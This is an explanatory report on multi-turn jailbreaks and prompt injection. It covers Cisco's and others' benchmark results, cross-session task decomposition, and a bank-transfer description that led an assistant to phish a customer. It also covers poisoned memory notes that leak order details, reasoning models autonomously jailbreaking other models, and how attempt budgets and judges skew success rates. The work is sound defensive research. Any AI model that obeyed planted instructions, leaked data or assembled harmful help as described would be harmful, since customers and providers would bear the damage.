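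The technology company Cisco tested similar attack families in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) and *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). Cisco also counts misdirection, in which the attacker keeps the context ambiguous, and doesn't separate step-by-step compliance from Crescendo. Conley and Chang say real attackers behave in these ways, but their results come from attacks Cisco ran itself. According to *SafeDialBench*, different families exploit different weaknesses, so a model that resists one may still be vulnerable to another.

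Splitting a task differs from the other methods because the model may never write anything forbidden. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares it to someone building a robot who asks about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in separate chats, then combines the answers. An attacker can do the same with a harmful project, and the provider can't see the answers being combined.

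In experiments by Liao and colleagues, a model with its refusals removed split each harmful goal into five innocent-looking questions. The target answered each one independently, and the first model combined the answers. Partial refusals didn't reliably prevent this. GPT-5.2 partly refused about a fifth of the questions, more than any other target, but its partial answers were still useful once combined. Outright refusals left less to combine, but a model that often refuses innocent-looking questions will also frustrate honest users. The attacker already has a model that refuses nothing, so the target helps only with the parts it can answer better than that model.

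Liao and colleagues also prove a result about how the danger changes as models improve. Suppose an attacker asks k questions. Let R be the probability that the assembled answers are dangerous, and R* the same probability for an ideal model that had learned its training data perfectly. Let Δ be the target's average excess loss, a measure of how far its answers depart from the ideal model's. Then

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

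If the training data contain the ingredients of a dangerous plan, R* may be high, and R has to move towards it as Δ shrinks. The result doesn't imply that every larger model is more dangerous, and it is uninformative unless Δ is small. With five questions, the right side reaches 1 when Δ is 0.4, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Because Δ covers whole answers, it could easily exceed 0.4 when the answers are long.

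### An indirect injection, step by step

A bank transfer can carry an indirect injection. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe one that their security company, Blue41, found while testing a digital bank. The tester sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the transfer's description. When the customer later asked the bank's assistant a routine question about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the records, including the description, and passed them to the model. The model followed the instructions and told the customer to confirm their identity again. This phishing message appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention real transactions.

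The bank's filter caught a crude version of the attack. The version that succeeded looked like an ordinary transaction description and became dangerous only once the assistant retrieved it and the model responded. This is Blue41's own account of a controlled demonstration, and the company says it and the bank confirmed that the fixes worked. An outsider who planted such text wouldn't see the assistant's reply to the victim, but one with an account at the same bank could first test the text on their own account.

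The demonstration ended with a misleading message, but an attack can go further if the assistant has tools, as in the support-email agent that Van hamme and colleagues modelled. After the agent reads the attacker's attachment, the model requests a search of the customer database. The application runs the search with the agent's permissions and returns the records to the model. The model then requests an email sending the records to the attacker. Reading attachments, looking up customers and sending replies are all part of the agent's normal work, so no single step has to look strange.

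A task already under way may make the model less careful. Shida and colleagues inserted harmful tool calls into legitimate tasks and found that gpt-oss-20b nearly always let them through. They call this "contextual inertia", meaning that once the context suggests a user is doing legitimate work, that expectation outweighs the safety check on the next action.

Some agents also save notes in one session and load them in later ones. If planted text gets the agent to save an instruction as a note, that instruction can outlast the email or web page it came from. Suppose a malicious message led the shop's assistant to save a false rule about where to send order confirmations. If an honest customer placed an order a week later, the assistant would load the rule and send their details to the attacker. Starting a new conversation wouldn't help, because the assistant would load the same note. Nothing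 the customer typed would explain the leak, so the shop would need a record of when the assistant saved each note and what it had been reading at the time.

### What checks at each level can detect

A filter that checks one message at a time examines only the current message, qₜ, and not the history that also shapes the reply. This works against a single-turn attack that the filter can interpret. *THRD* (2026) describes multi-turn attacks as gradually accumulating partial compliance, which leaves the filter little to detect in any one message. Lowering the filter's threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because an honest customer might send the same messages.

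Conversation-level checks take earlier turns into account. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, proposes an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each part of a reply in the context of the whole conversation. It can detect a harmful answer in which innocent words stand for dangerous ones, if the conversation shows what the words mean. A check like this can also detect gradual steering, but it can't link one conversation to another, and it may miss refusals that the attacker has edited out.

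Account-level checks can make some of those connections. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to find earlier questions that serve the same purpose as a new one, even if the subjects differ. For example, someone planning to sell fake concert tickets might ask separately about security features, home printing and resale sites. A second model then judges the new question alongside the retrieved ones. It flagged about half of the questions that belonged to harmful tasks when given one retrieved question, and just over three quarters when given five. With five, 91% of its flags were correct.

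In ordinary use, a far larger share of the flags would be wrong. If half of the test questions belonged to harmful tasks, those figures imply the system wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. If only one question in a thousand belonged to a harmful task, about 99 of every 100 flags would be on innocent users. A provider could use the flags to choose cases for closer review, but not to ban people automatically.

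The search also has trouble with questions that look alike. Liao and colleagues hid their test questions among 50,000 real user messages, and the closest match came from the right task 96% of the time. That fell to 77% when they added similar questions with other purposes. An attacker can avoid the search by spreading the parts over several accounts or providers. The provider also has to store and search its users' private conversations. Liao and colleagues had no access to real usage logs and say their experiments don't show how common such attacks are.

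Action-level checks examine which tool an agent is about to use, on whose data and where the result will go. They don't depend on recognising the attack. The rule that the shop's chatbot can't look up other customers' orders holds whether the cause is a jailbreak, a planted note or an honest mistake. Such a rule doesn't stop an attacker from misusing a permitted action, for example by planting an instruction to cancel the customer's own order. It also wouldn't have stopped the phishing message in the bank's app, because the assistant only had to write a reply.

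## Experiments comparing single-turn and multi-turn attacks

Until 2024, researchers mostly tested jailbreak defences with automated single-turn attacks, and several defences seemed almost unbreakable. Li and colleagues instead gave experienced human testers an ordinary chat window and 30 minutes per harmful request, with no limit on the number of messages. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result.

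The testers tried 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, on four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. They succeeded on 51.7% of requests against one defence and on 70.4% to 87.9% against the other three. For comparison, the team ran six automated single-turn attacks against three of the defences and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked. These attacks succeeded on 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3% of requests. The fourth defence's developers had reported a 0% attack success rate in their own tests. The team also published a collection of 537 successful multi-turn jailbreaks, with about five prompts in each.

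About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. That doesn't prove the extra turns made the attacks succeed, because the human testers had other advantages over the automated attacks. They could think of new ideas, and they had a time limit instead of a limit on queries or compute. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison and suggest that a later study could restrict human testers to a single message.

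### Eight open-weight models

In November 2025, Chang and colleagues at Cisco reported tests of eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts. They also automated the multi-turn attacks, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the attacker's messages in 499 conversations, which averaged five to ten turns, and to judge whether the attacks had succeeded.

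| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 |

Chang and colleagues describe the success rate of multi-turn attacks as two to ten times higher than that of single-turn attacks, though their figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5. The average success rate was 13.1% for single-turn attacks and 64.2% for multi-turn attacks.

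Gemma 3 1B had a higher single-turn attack success rate than four of the other models but the lowest multi-turn rate. Chang and colleagues attribute the low multi-turn rate to Google's emphasis on safety. But the model is also by far the smallest in the group, so it may just have been worse at giving the detailed answers the attacker wanted.

The attacker model was already old at the time, and a better one might have been more effective. The single-turn prompts also came from a different collection than the 96 goals used in the conversations, so the ratios don't measure the effect of pursuing the same goal over more turns.

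### Fifteen closed models

In May 2026, Conley and Chang published a larger comparison of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts (30,090 in total) and about 466 multi-turn attacks (6,986 in total). The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows results for nine of the 15 models.

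| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
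| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Gemini 3 Pro did much worse in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, while all three of Amazon's Nova models did much better. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn attack success rate of the 15 models and the lowest multi-turn rate.

The Nova results are odd, because an attacker with several turns can always open with the best single prompt available. If both tests had used the same goals and equally good attackers, the multi-turn success rate would almost certainly have been at least as high as the single-turn rate. Most likely, Cisco's single prompts included some that worked especially well on the Nova models, and the multi-turn attacker didn't use them. The positive gaps could also partly reflect differences between the two sets of attacks, so the last column isn't a reliable measure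 of the effect of adding turns.

A low single-turn rate was somewhat informative, since every model below 5% on single prompts stayed below 25% in the multi-turn test. But Phi-4 went from 6% to 54% in the earlier study, so a low rate isn't a reliable guide. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, tested four open models on which its single-turn attack never succeeded, so their single-turn scores were identical. When the attacker split each request over several turns, success rates ranged from 5.0% for OLMo 3.1 to 75.7% for DeepSeek-R1, even with a monitor watching the conversation.

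A model's settings can affect ASR as much as the choice of model. xAI offers Grok 4.1 Fast with or without reasoning, a setting that has the model work through a problem before it answers. In Cisco's tests, turning reasoning on cut multi-turn ASR from 88.30% to 43.47%. Cisco tested this on only one model, so other models may respond differently. A company that turns reasoning off to save time or money shouldn't rely on results from a test that had it on.

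Attack success depended more on the model than on the attacker's strategy. Conley and Chang compared five strategies, and average success ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play. For each strategy, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. Among the open-weight models, every strategy succeeded against Mistral Large 2 at least 89% of the time, while none succeeded against Gemma more than 33% of the time. But the ranking of the strategies changed from model to model. Rewording a refused request was the least successful strategy against Mistral and the most successful against Gemma, so a test with only one strategy could miss a model's main weakness.

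### How far the Cisco figures apply

Conley and Chang tested bare models, and tests of finished products can give quite different results. They also chose some prompts because those were known to work. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting rates don't estimate how often real attackers succeed.

The success labels came from Cisco's existing data and were not rechecked. They cover harms that vary widely in seriousness. Profanity, for example, was among the types of content that single prompts obtained most often. In the multi-turn test, success ranged from 3.70% for requests about bomb threats to 61.33% for requests about murder, so a different mix of requests would have produced different overall rates. Each of those categories had only a few attacks per model.

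The multi-turn rates are percentages of attacks, and Cisco recorded almost five attacks per conversation, so the rates don't show the share of conversations in which the attacker eventually succeeded. With about 466 attacks per model, differences of two or three points mean little. For example, GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate was 1.2 points higher than GPT-5.2's, which is too small a difference to rank them.

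Cisco sells AI security products, including the testing platform it used for the 2025 study, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models need more protection. However, it published the Nova results prominently, even though they complicate its argument that single-turn tests understate the risk. Cisco also says that models with wide gaps tended to come from companies that emphasise capability in public. Only a few companies made the models in the two studies, so this could easily be a coincidence.

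### Comparing attacks by number of turns

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations of different lengths. Its dataset contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. Language models wrote the scripts. The team tested the scripts on other models, kept those that worked and used them to train models to write better scripts. A separate tool then wrote single-turn attacks for the same goals.

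The scripted conversations succeeded more often than the single prompts, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. Song and colleagues found that six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points in the five categories of harm where single prompts had done worst.

That figure probably exaggerates the effect of length. The conversations were included because they had already worked on other models, and the paper mentions no similar selection for the single prompts. Picking the categories with the lowest single-turn scores adds to the exaggeration, because some of those scores will have been low by chance.

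In a smaller but more informative experiment, Song and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests from another dataset unchanged, then had their scriptwriters turn the same requests into conversations. The table shows the share that succeeded in each form.

| Target model | One turn | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
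| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gains here range from about 3 to 13 points. Against Llama, the longest conversations did worse than the medium ones, perhaps because the scriptwriters had trained mostly on conversations of up to six turns. With only 50 requests, the smallest gains could be due to chance. The single-turn prompts were the original requests, undisguised, so a skilled single-turn attacker might have closed some of the gap.

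### Do the turns themselves matter?

An attacker who gets more turns usually gains several advantages at once. The target's earlier replies stay in its context, the attacker can learn from them, and there are more chances to succeed. *AutoAdv* (2025), for example, reported that its automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time with a single prompt and 86% with five turns. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the conversation itself. Testing the same attacker with one message in each of five new chats would help answer that.

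Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *One-Shot is Enough* that packing the content of a multi-turn attack into one prompt can work as well as the original conversation or better. Like Bullwinkel's experiment with pasted histories, this suggests that the target doesn't always need to receive the content in stages. The turns may often be just a way of finding content that works, which other people may then be able to use in a single message. The comparison somewhat favoured the single prompts, because the original conversations couldn't adapt to new targets and the researchers counted the best of several packed versions. Even so, a limit on conversation length may not stop an attack that somebody developed over many turns.

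Attackers can also gain from extra turns when the target remembers nothing. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 scenarios, the defending model treated every message as a new conversation, while the attacking model could read all earlier replies. The attacker's first message succeeded 0–1% of the time, but with 15 rounds the success rate rose to 8.3–19.0%. Since the defender had no memory, the improvement must have come from feedback and extra attempts. The first-message figure may be low partly because an attacker with 15 rounds can use the first one to explore.

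Some attacks that researchers call multi-turn succeed mostly on the first turn. *PsychJail* (2026) trained an attacking model to persuade four targets in conversations of up to five turns. Its successful attacks usually worked with the first message, and the average successful turn was between 1.20 and 1.37. The training rewarded early success, so this doesn't show that later turns are useless in general. But a high success rate in a multi-turn test can consist mostly of single-turn successes, so researchers should report the turn on which each attack worked.

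The gain from multiple turns can also come mostly from a single technique. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get a payment agent to make unauthorized transfers. At three of its difficulty levels, attacks built around forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Attacks using false claims of authority went from 5 successes in 18,885 attempts to 13 in 17,666, and the other types hardly changed. Checking receipts against the payment system would stop most of the successful attacks, but a company that saw only the overall increase might spend its money on monitoring conversations instead.

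These results suggest that defensive priorities should depend on the attacker. An attacker who can read every reply and try again benefits from extra turns even if the system keeps no history, so it is worth limiting retries as well as memory. Multi-turn success rates are of little use for estimating the risk from an attacker who plants instructions in a web page and never sees the reply.

### Models that run the conversation themselves

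The successful human attacks in Li's HarmBench experiment took an average of 13 to 17 minutes each, depending on the defence, so attacking many targets takes a lot of human time. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gave the work to four reasoning models instead. Each attacking model held ten-turn conversations with nine target models in pursuit of 70 harmful goals. After the initial instructions, the attacking models planned and ran the conversations without human help.

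The 97.14% success rate reported by Hagendorff and colleagues is the share of goals achieved (68 of 70), not the share of conversations that succeeded. They tested each goal in 36 conversations, one for every pairing of attacker and target, and counted it as achieved if any of these produced an answer with the highest harm score. The results for individual targets are more useful to a defender. At least one attacker succeeded on 90% of the goals against DeepSeek-V3, but on only 2.86% against Claude 4 Sonnet.

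The attacker models' success rates varied just as much. DeepSeek-R1 achieved 90% of the goals against at least one target, and Qwen3 235B achieved 12.86%. Qwen's messages to the target often included its plan, and sometimes read as if its task were to prevent the jailbreak.

Two further experiments tested whether the attacking models were responsible for the attacks' success. Sending the harmful requests directly to the targets almost never produced the most harmful kind of answer. When DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, played the attacker on a subset of the goals, only four of 900 replies reached the highest score. This suggests that reasoning helps, although only one non-reasoning attacker was tested. The direct requests were also plain, so the study doesn't show how a well-written single-turn attack would have compared.

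Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking has become cheap and accessible to people without expertise. But the attacking models needed detailed instructions rather than a brief order to jailbreak the target, and the researchers withheld those instructions for security reasons. An unskilled attacker would therefore need to write good instructions or get them from someone else, but could then reuse them against many targets at little cost.

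A simple defence did well in the same study. The researchers added a fixed reminder to every message the target received, to refuse if the user had sought something harmful in any earlier message. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten of the goals, only five of 900 attack messages led to an answer with the highest harm score. An operator could add such a reminder without retraining the model. But the researchers didn't measure how often it would make the model refuse honest users, and an attacker who knew about the reminder might find a way around it.

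Other automated attackers differ in how much they plan in advance. Zhang and colleagues compared five of them using the same limits on attempts and stricter judging. Many success rates were lower than previously reported, and the attacks' ranking changed. Crescendo and X-Teaming ranked highest. Both write each message after seeing the target's last reply, while the other three plan their messages beforehand. Crescendo's success rate fell substantially when the researchers replaced its message-writing component with one from another attack. They then combined the best components of Crescendo and X-Teaming, and the new attack outperformed both originals on 19 of 21 target models.

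A single automated attacker can miss weaknesses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone.

### Models released since mid-2026

AI companies have released new models since Cisco's May study. Cisco tests models with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, posts the results on a public leaderboard, and adds new models as they come out.

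In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI instead estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one method that works across many harmful requests) for less than an estimated $14,000. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs for the four models differed by a factor of more than 100.

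FAR.AI's figures don't separate single-turn from multi-turn attacks, but they are easier to use in a threat model because a defender can compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker stands to gain. They are also partly consistent with Cisco's results. In the May study, earlier Grok and Gemini models had the highest multi-turn success rates, while the Claude and GPT models had much lower ones.

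## How attempt budgets and judges change the results

An attack success rate means little unless the researchers also report how many attempts the attacker had, what counted as a success and who judged the replies. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison of two jailbreaks, GCG and Generation Exploitation, on Llama 2 13B. GCG adds an optimised string of text to each request, and it got one reply per request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and samples eight replies under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising of those 392 replies, and the attack counted as a success if that reply was harmful. GCG scored 31% and Generation Exploitation 89%, but the scores don't show which method is better because the attacks had such different numbers of attempts.

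Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B unmodified requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, with about 50 tries each, the best one scored 88%. The judges weren't identical, but repeated tries can evidently account for much of a jailbreak's apparent strength.

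### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and no attempt affects any other. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attacker makes 50 attempts, the probability that they all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The attacker therefore has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

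| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

### Why real attempts aren't independent

The formula uses a single value of p, but some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose an attacker has a 4% chance per attempt on half of their requests and no chance on the rest, for an average of 2%. After 50 attempts per request, they will have succeeded on 87% of the easier half, or 43.5% of all requests. The formula gives 64% when p is 2%. Whenever the odds vary between requests, putting the average into the formula overstates the effect of repetition.

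Prompt injection tests show a similar pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

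Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out a better way to extrapolate. They ran three automated attacks on two models, with up to 1,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests. If ASR(n) is the share of requests that succeed within n attempts, the share that still resist after a larger number N is approximately

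1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

α comes from fitting a curve to the success rates of individual requests, and it is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. If α is 0.5, the attacker must make four times as many attempts to halve the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. If every attempt instead had an independent 2% chance of success, each additional 34 or so attempts would halve that share.

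When Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000, their method was off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which measured each request's success rate separately and entered it into the basic formula, was off by 12 points. It almost always underestimated, because it assigns a success rate of zero to any request that failed in all 100 attempts. Testers can also overestimate the result if they start from an average rate instead of short tests of each request.

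The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini used a trained model to write text that was appended to each request. A cruder attack randomly changed letters and capitalization. The trained model did better with one attempt, but the crude attack was ahead by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the crude attack had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

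Repeating an attack helps only if something changes between attempts. If an attacker resends the same prompt and the system always gives the same reply, 50 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) suggests checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means that almost every reply was different.

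An attacker who reads a refusal and writes a better prompt is more likely to succeed on the next attempt, so a formula based on the first attempt's success rate will understate their success. This learning probably explains part of the improvement over 15 rounds in *Adaptive Adversaries*.

Turns within a conversation are even less like independent attempts, because the target's replies depend on earlier turns. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) took successful multi-turn attacks, removed one earlier exchange at a time and regenerated the target's last reply. The attack then failed in 47.1% of cases, although some of those failures may be due to chance variation in the new reply. They also found that attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, while attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. An attacker refused by gpt-oss-20b may therefore do better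 to start a new chat than to continue the old one.

### What the percentage counts

In Conley and Chang's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, single-prompt attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time and multi-turn attacks 11.16%. If each attempt independently had a 2.19% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 10.5% with five attempts and 12.4% with six. The whole gap could therefore, in principle, come from having about five chances instead of one.

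The data can't establish that. The two tests used different prompts, so the chance of success for any one message in the multi-turn test may not be 2.19%. The units also differ, because the formula would predict the share of conversations with at least one success, while Cisco's 11.16% is a share of individual attacks.

Researchers can also count a request as a success only if every attempt works, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the success rate is pᵏ, which falls as k grows. An attack that works 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. The stricter measure suits an attacker who needs a prompt to work reliably, for example to sell it.

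Few developers publish enough to tell these cases apart. In a comparison from around May 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for different numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta showed no results for repeated attempts.

### How a judge's mistakes change the score

Most studies use a language model as the judge, since people can't read tens of thousands of replies. Suppose the true success rate is r, the judge recognises a share t of the real successes, and it wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes. The measured rate will on average be

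t · r + f · (1 − r)

Chouldechova and colleagues show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In their example, attacks on both systems truly succeed 50% of the time. On one system, the judge catches 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, which gives a score of 60%. On the other, it catches 76% and wrongly counts 16%, for a score of 46%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is about 80% on both systems. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of replying safely for a harmful answer.

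Repeated attempts amplify the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and researchers count a request as broken after one success in 50 attempts, a safe system will appear to fail on almost 40% of requests. When a very large budget produces a high success rate, researchers therefore need to check at least a sample of the successes by hand.

A perfect judge wouldn't help if the requests were harmless. One collection of 160 supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of its ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules. They used the same collection in their test of Llama 2 7B, so some of the 83% are probably answers the model was right to give.

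### Five multi-turn attacks under the same rules

The most thorough test of these effects on multi-turn attacks is MT-JailBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026. They rebuilt five published attacks from interchangeable parts and ran them on the same 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. Each attack has five parts:

- The judge scores the target's replies.
- The strategy is the general plan, such as a persona or a sequence of topics.
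- Prompt generation turns the plan into messages.
- Refinement rewrites a message that failed.
- Flow control decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop.

The five attacks are Crescendo, X-Teaming and three that plan their messages in advance. Of those three, Chain of Attack checks whether the replies are getting closer in meaning to the goal, Foot-in-the-Door moves from a harmless request to the harmful one in small steps, and ActorBreaker builds the conversation around people or things connected with the goal.

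Each attack ran with a large budget of up to 50 interactions and a small budget of up to 10, where an interaction is one message to the target and its reply. Both budgets allowed five turns per conversation. Attacks could not restart after a failure under the small budget, while the large budget let X-Teaming try ten strategies and ActorBreaker try five sets of messages.

Zhang and colleagues scored the results first with each attack's own judge, and then with a stricter count that included only the successes that three judges agreed on. All three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions. The instructions from Chain of Attack were lenient, and gave as an example of success a reply that declines the request but offers something related. The table shows the results against GPT-5.

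| Attack | Own judge, large budget | Own judge, small budget | Three judges, large budget | Three judges, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack's successes fell from 129 of the 159 behaviours to 33 when all three judges had to agree, and to 18 when the small budget also applied, although the model and attack method stayed the same. Crescendo ranked last by the attacks' own standards but second under the strictest rules, and it ranked first under those rules against the other three targets (GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models).

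The attempt budget mattered most for attacks that depend on restarting or backtracking. Foot-in-the-Door lost few of its successes under the smaller budget but most of them under the stricter count. Its own judge counted more than twice as many successes for it as Chain of Attack's judge did, which suggests that a judge written for a particular attack may overstate that attack's success.

The strict figures aren't the true success rates either. Requiring three judges to agree removes some false successes but can also remove real ones, and because the judges are one model given three sets of instructions, they are likely to share some mistakes. Small differences between attacks therefore mean little, such as the one-behaviour gap between Chain of Attack and ActorBreaker under the strictest rules.

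Zhang and colleagues tested which part of an attack matters most by starting with Crescendo and swapping in parts from the other attacks, with GPT-4o as the target and up to 20 interactions. Prompt generation made the largest difference, while refinement and flow control had moderate effects. They used only one target, so the order could differ on other models. The attack they built by combining the best parts did worse than plain Crescendo on two of 21 models, both of them Claude.

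The same study also tested whether an attacker needs a variety of strategies. Crescendo's message-writer used one fixed strategy with some randomness, while X-Teaming's used a new strategy for each run. Crescendo had most of its successes within the first few runs, but after 15 runs the two had done about equally well. Defenders shouldn't expect to stop a patient attacker by blocking a known list of strategies, because random variation within one strategy can find about as many weaknesses.

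### How many attempts a deployment allows

A person can send ten messages in a few minutes and 50 easily in an evening, so the imaginary shop's bored customer could use up either MT-JailBench budget. Automated attackers can make far more attempts. In three of the combinations of attack, target and judge that Feng and colleagues tested, attacks needed between 223 and 484 attempts per request to succeed on 95% of requests.

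Rate limits slow an attacker down without changing the odds that each attempt succeeds. An attack with a 2% chance of success needs 50 attempts on average, so a limit of 20 messages an hour delays success by about two and a half hours on average. That delay is useful only if somebody reads the alerts during that time.

Bans work better if new accounts are expensive. Suppose the shop closes an account after ten failed attacks. An attacker with a 2% chance per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding before the ban, and so needs between five and six accounts on average. If messages cost one cent and accounts are free, the average success costs about 50 cents. If each account needs a new $5 phone number, the average rises to about $28. That would put off someone who wants to embarrass the shop, but not someone who expects to sell its customer records.

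A ban also depends on recognising failed attacks. Refusals are the obvious signal, but the chatbot also refuses honest customers whose questions it misunderstands, and a careful multi-turn attacker may trigger few refusals. A shop that allows anonymous chats can ban only a device or network address, and attackers can change those.

Feedback determines how much an attacker gets out of each attempt. An attacker who reads every reply can stop at the first success and improve on near misses. If the chatbot always refuses with the same short message, the attacker learns less, but honest users also get less help. An attacker who can't see replies has to rely on indirect signs, such as stolen data arriving at a server they control.

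### Many tries at one system, or one try at many people

A jailbreaker usually needs only one success and can keep trying until they get it, so the relevant figure is the success rate over all the attempts they can make. Someone who plants instructions in an email may get one attempt per victim and never see the result, so the success rate on the first attempt matters more.

The success rate after one attempt can be far below the rate after many. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards, so an attacker's access can matter more than the number of attempts. Newer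 models can also be much more resistant to the first attempt. In one Anthropic test without safeguards, the success rate was 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Claude Opus 5, both with extended thinking.

An attacker using prompt injection can make up for a low success rate by reaching many assistants. If a planted message works on 2% of assistants and 10,000 of them read it, the attacker can expect about 200 successes. If the assistants of 50 employees at one company read it, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will follow it, the same as for 50 independent attempts on a single assistant at that success rate.

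The outcomes are unlikely to be independent, because the employees probably use the same assistant with the same filter. In the extreme case, the message has a 2% chance of working on everyone and otherwise works on no one. The expected number of victims stays the same, but the company's chance of any leak falls from 64% to 2%, and a leak would involve all 50 employees. A real attack would fall between this case and full independence.

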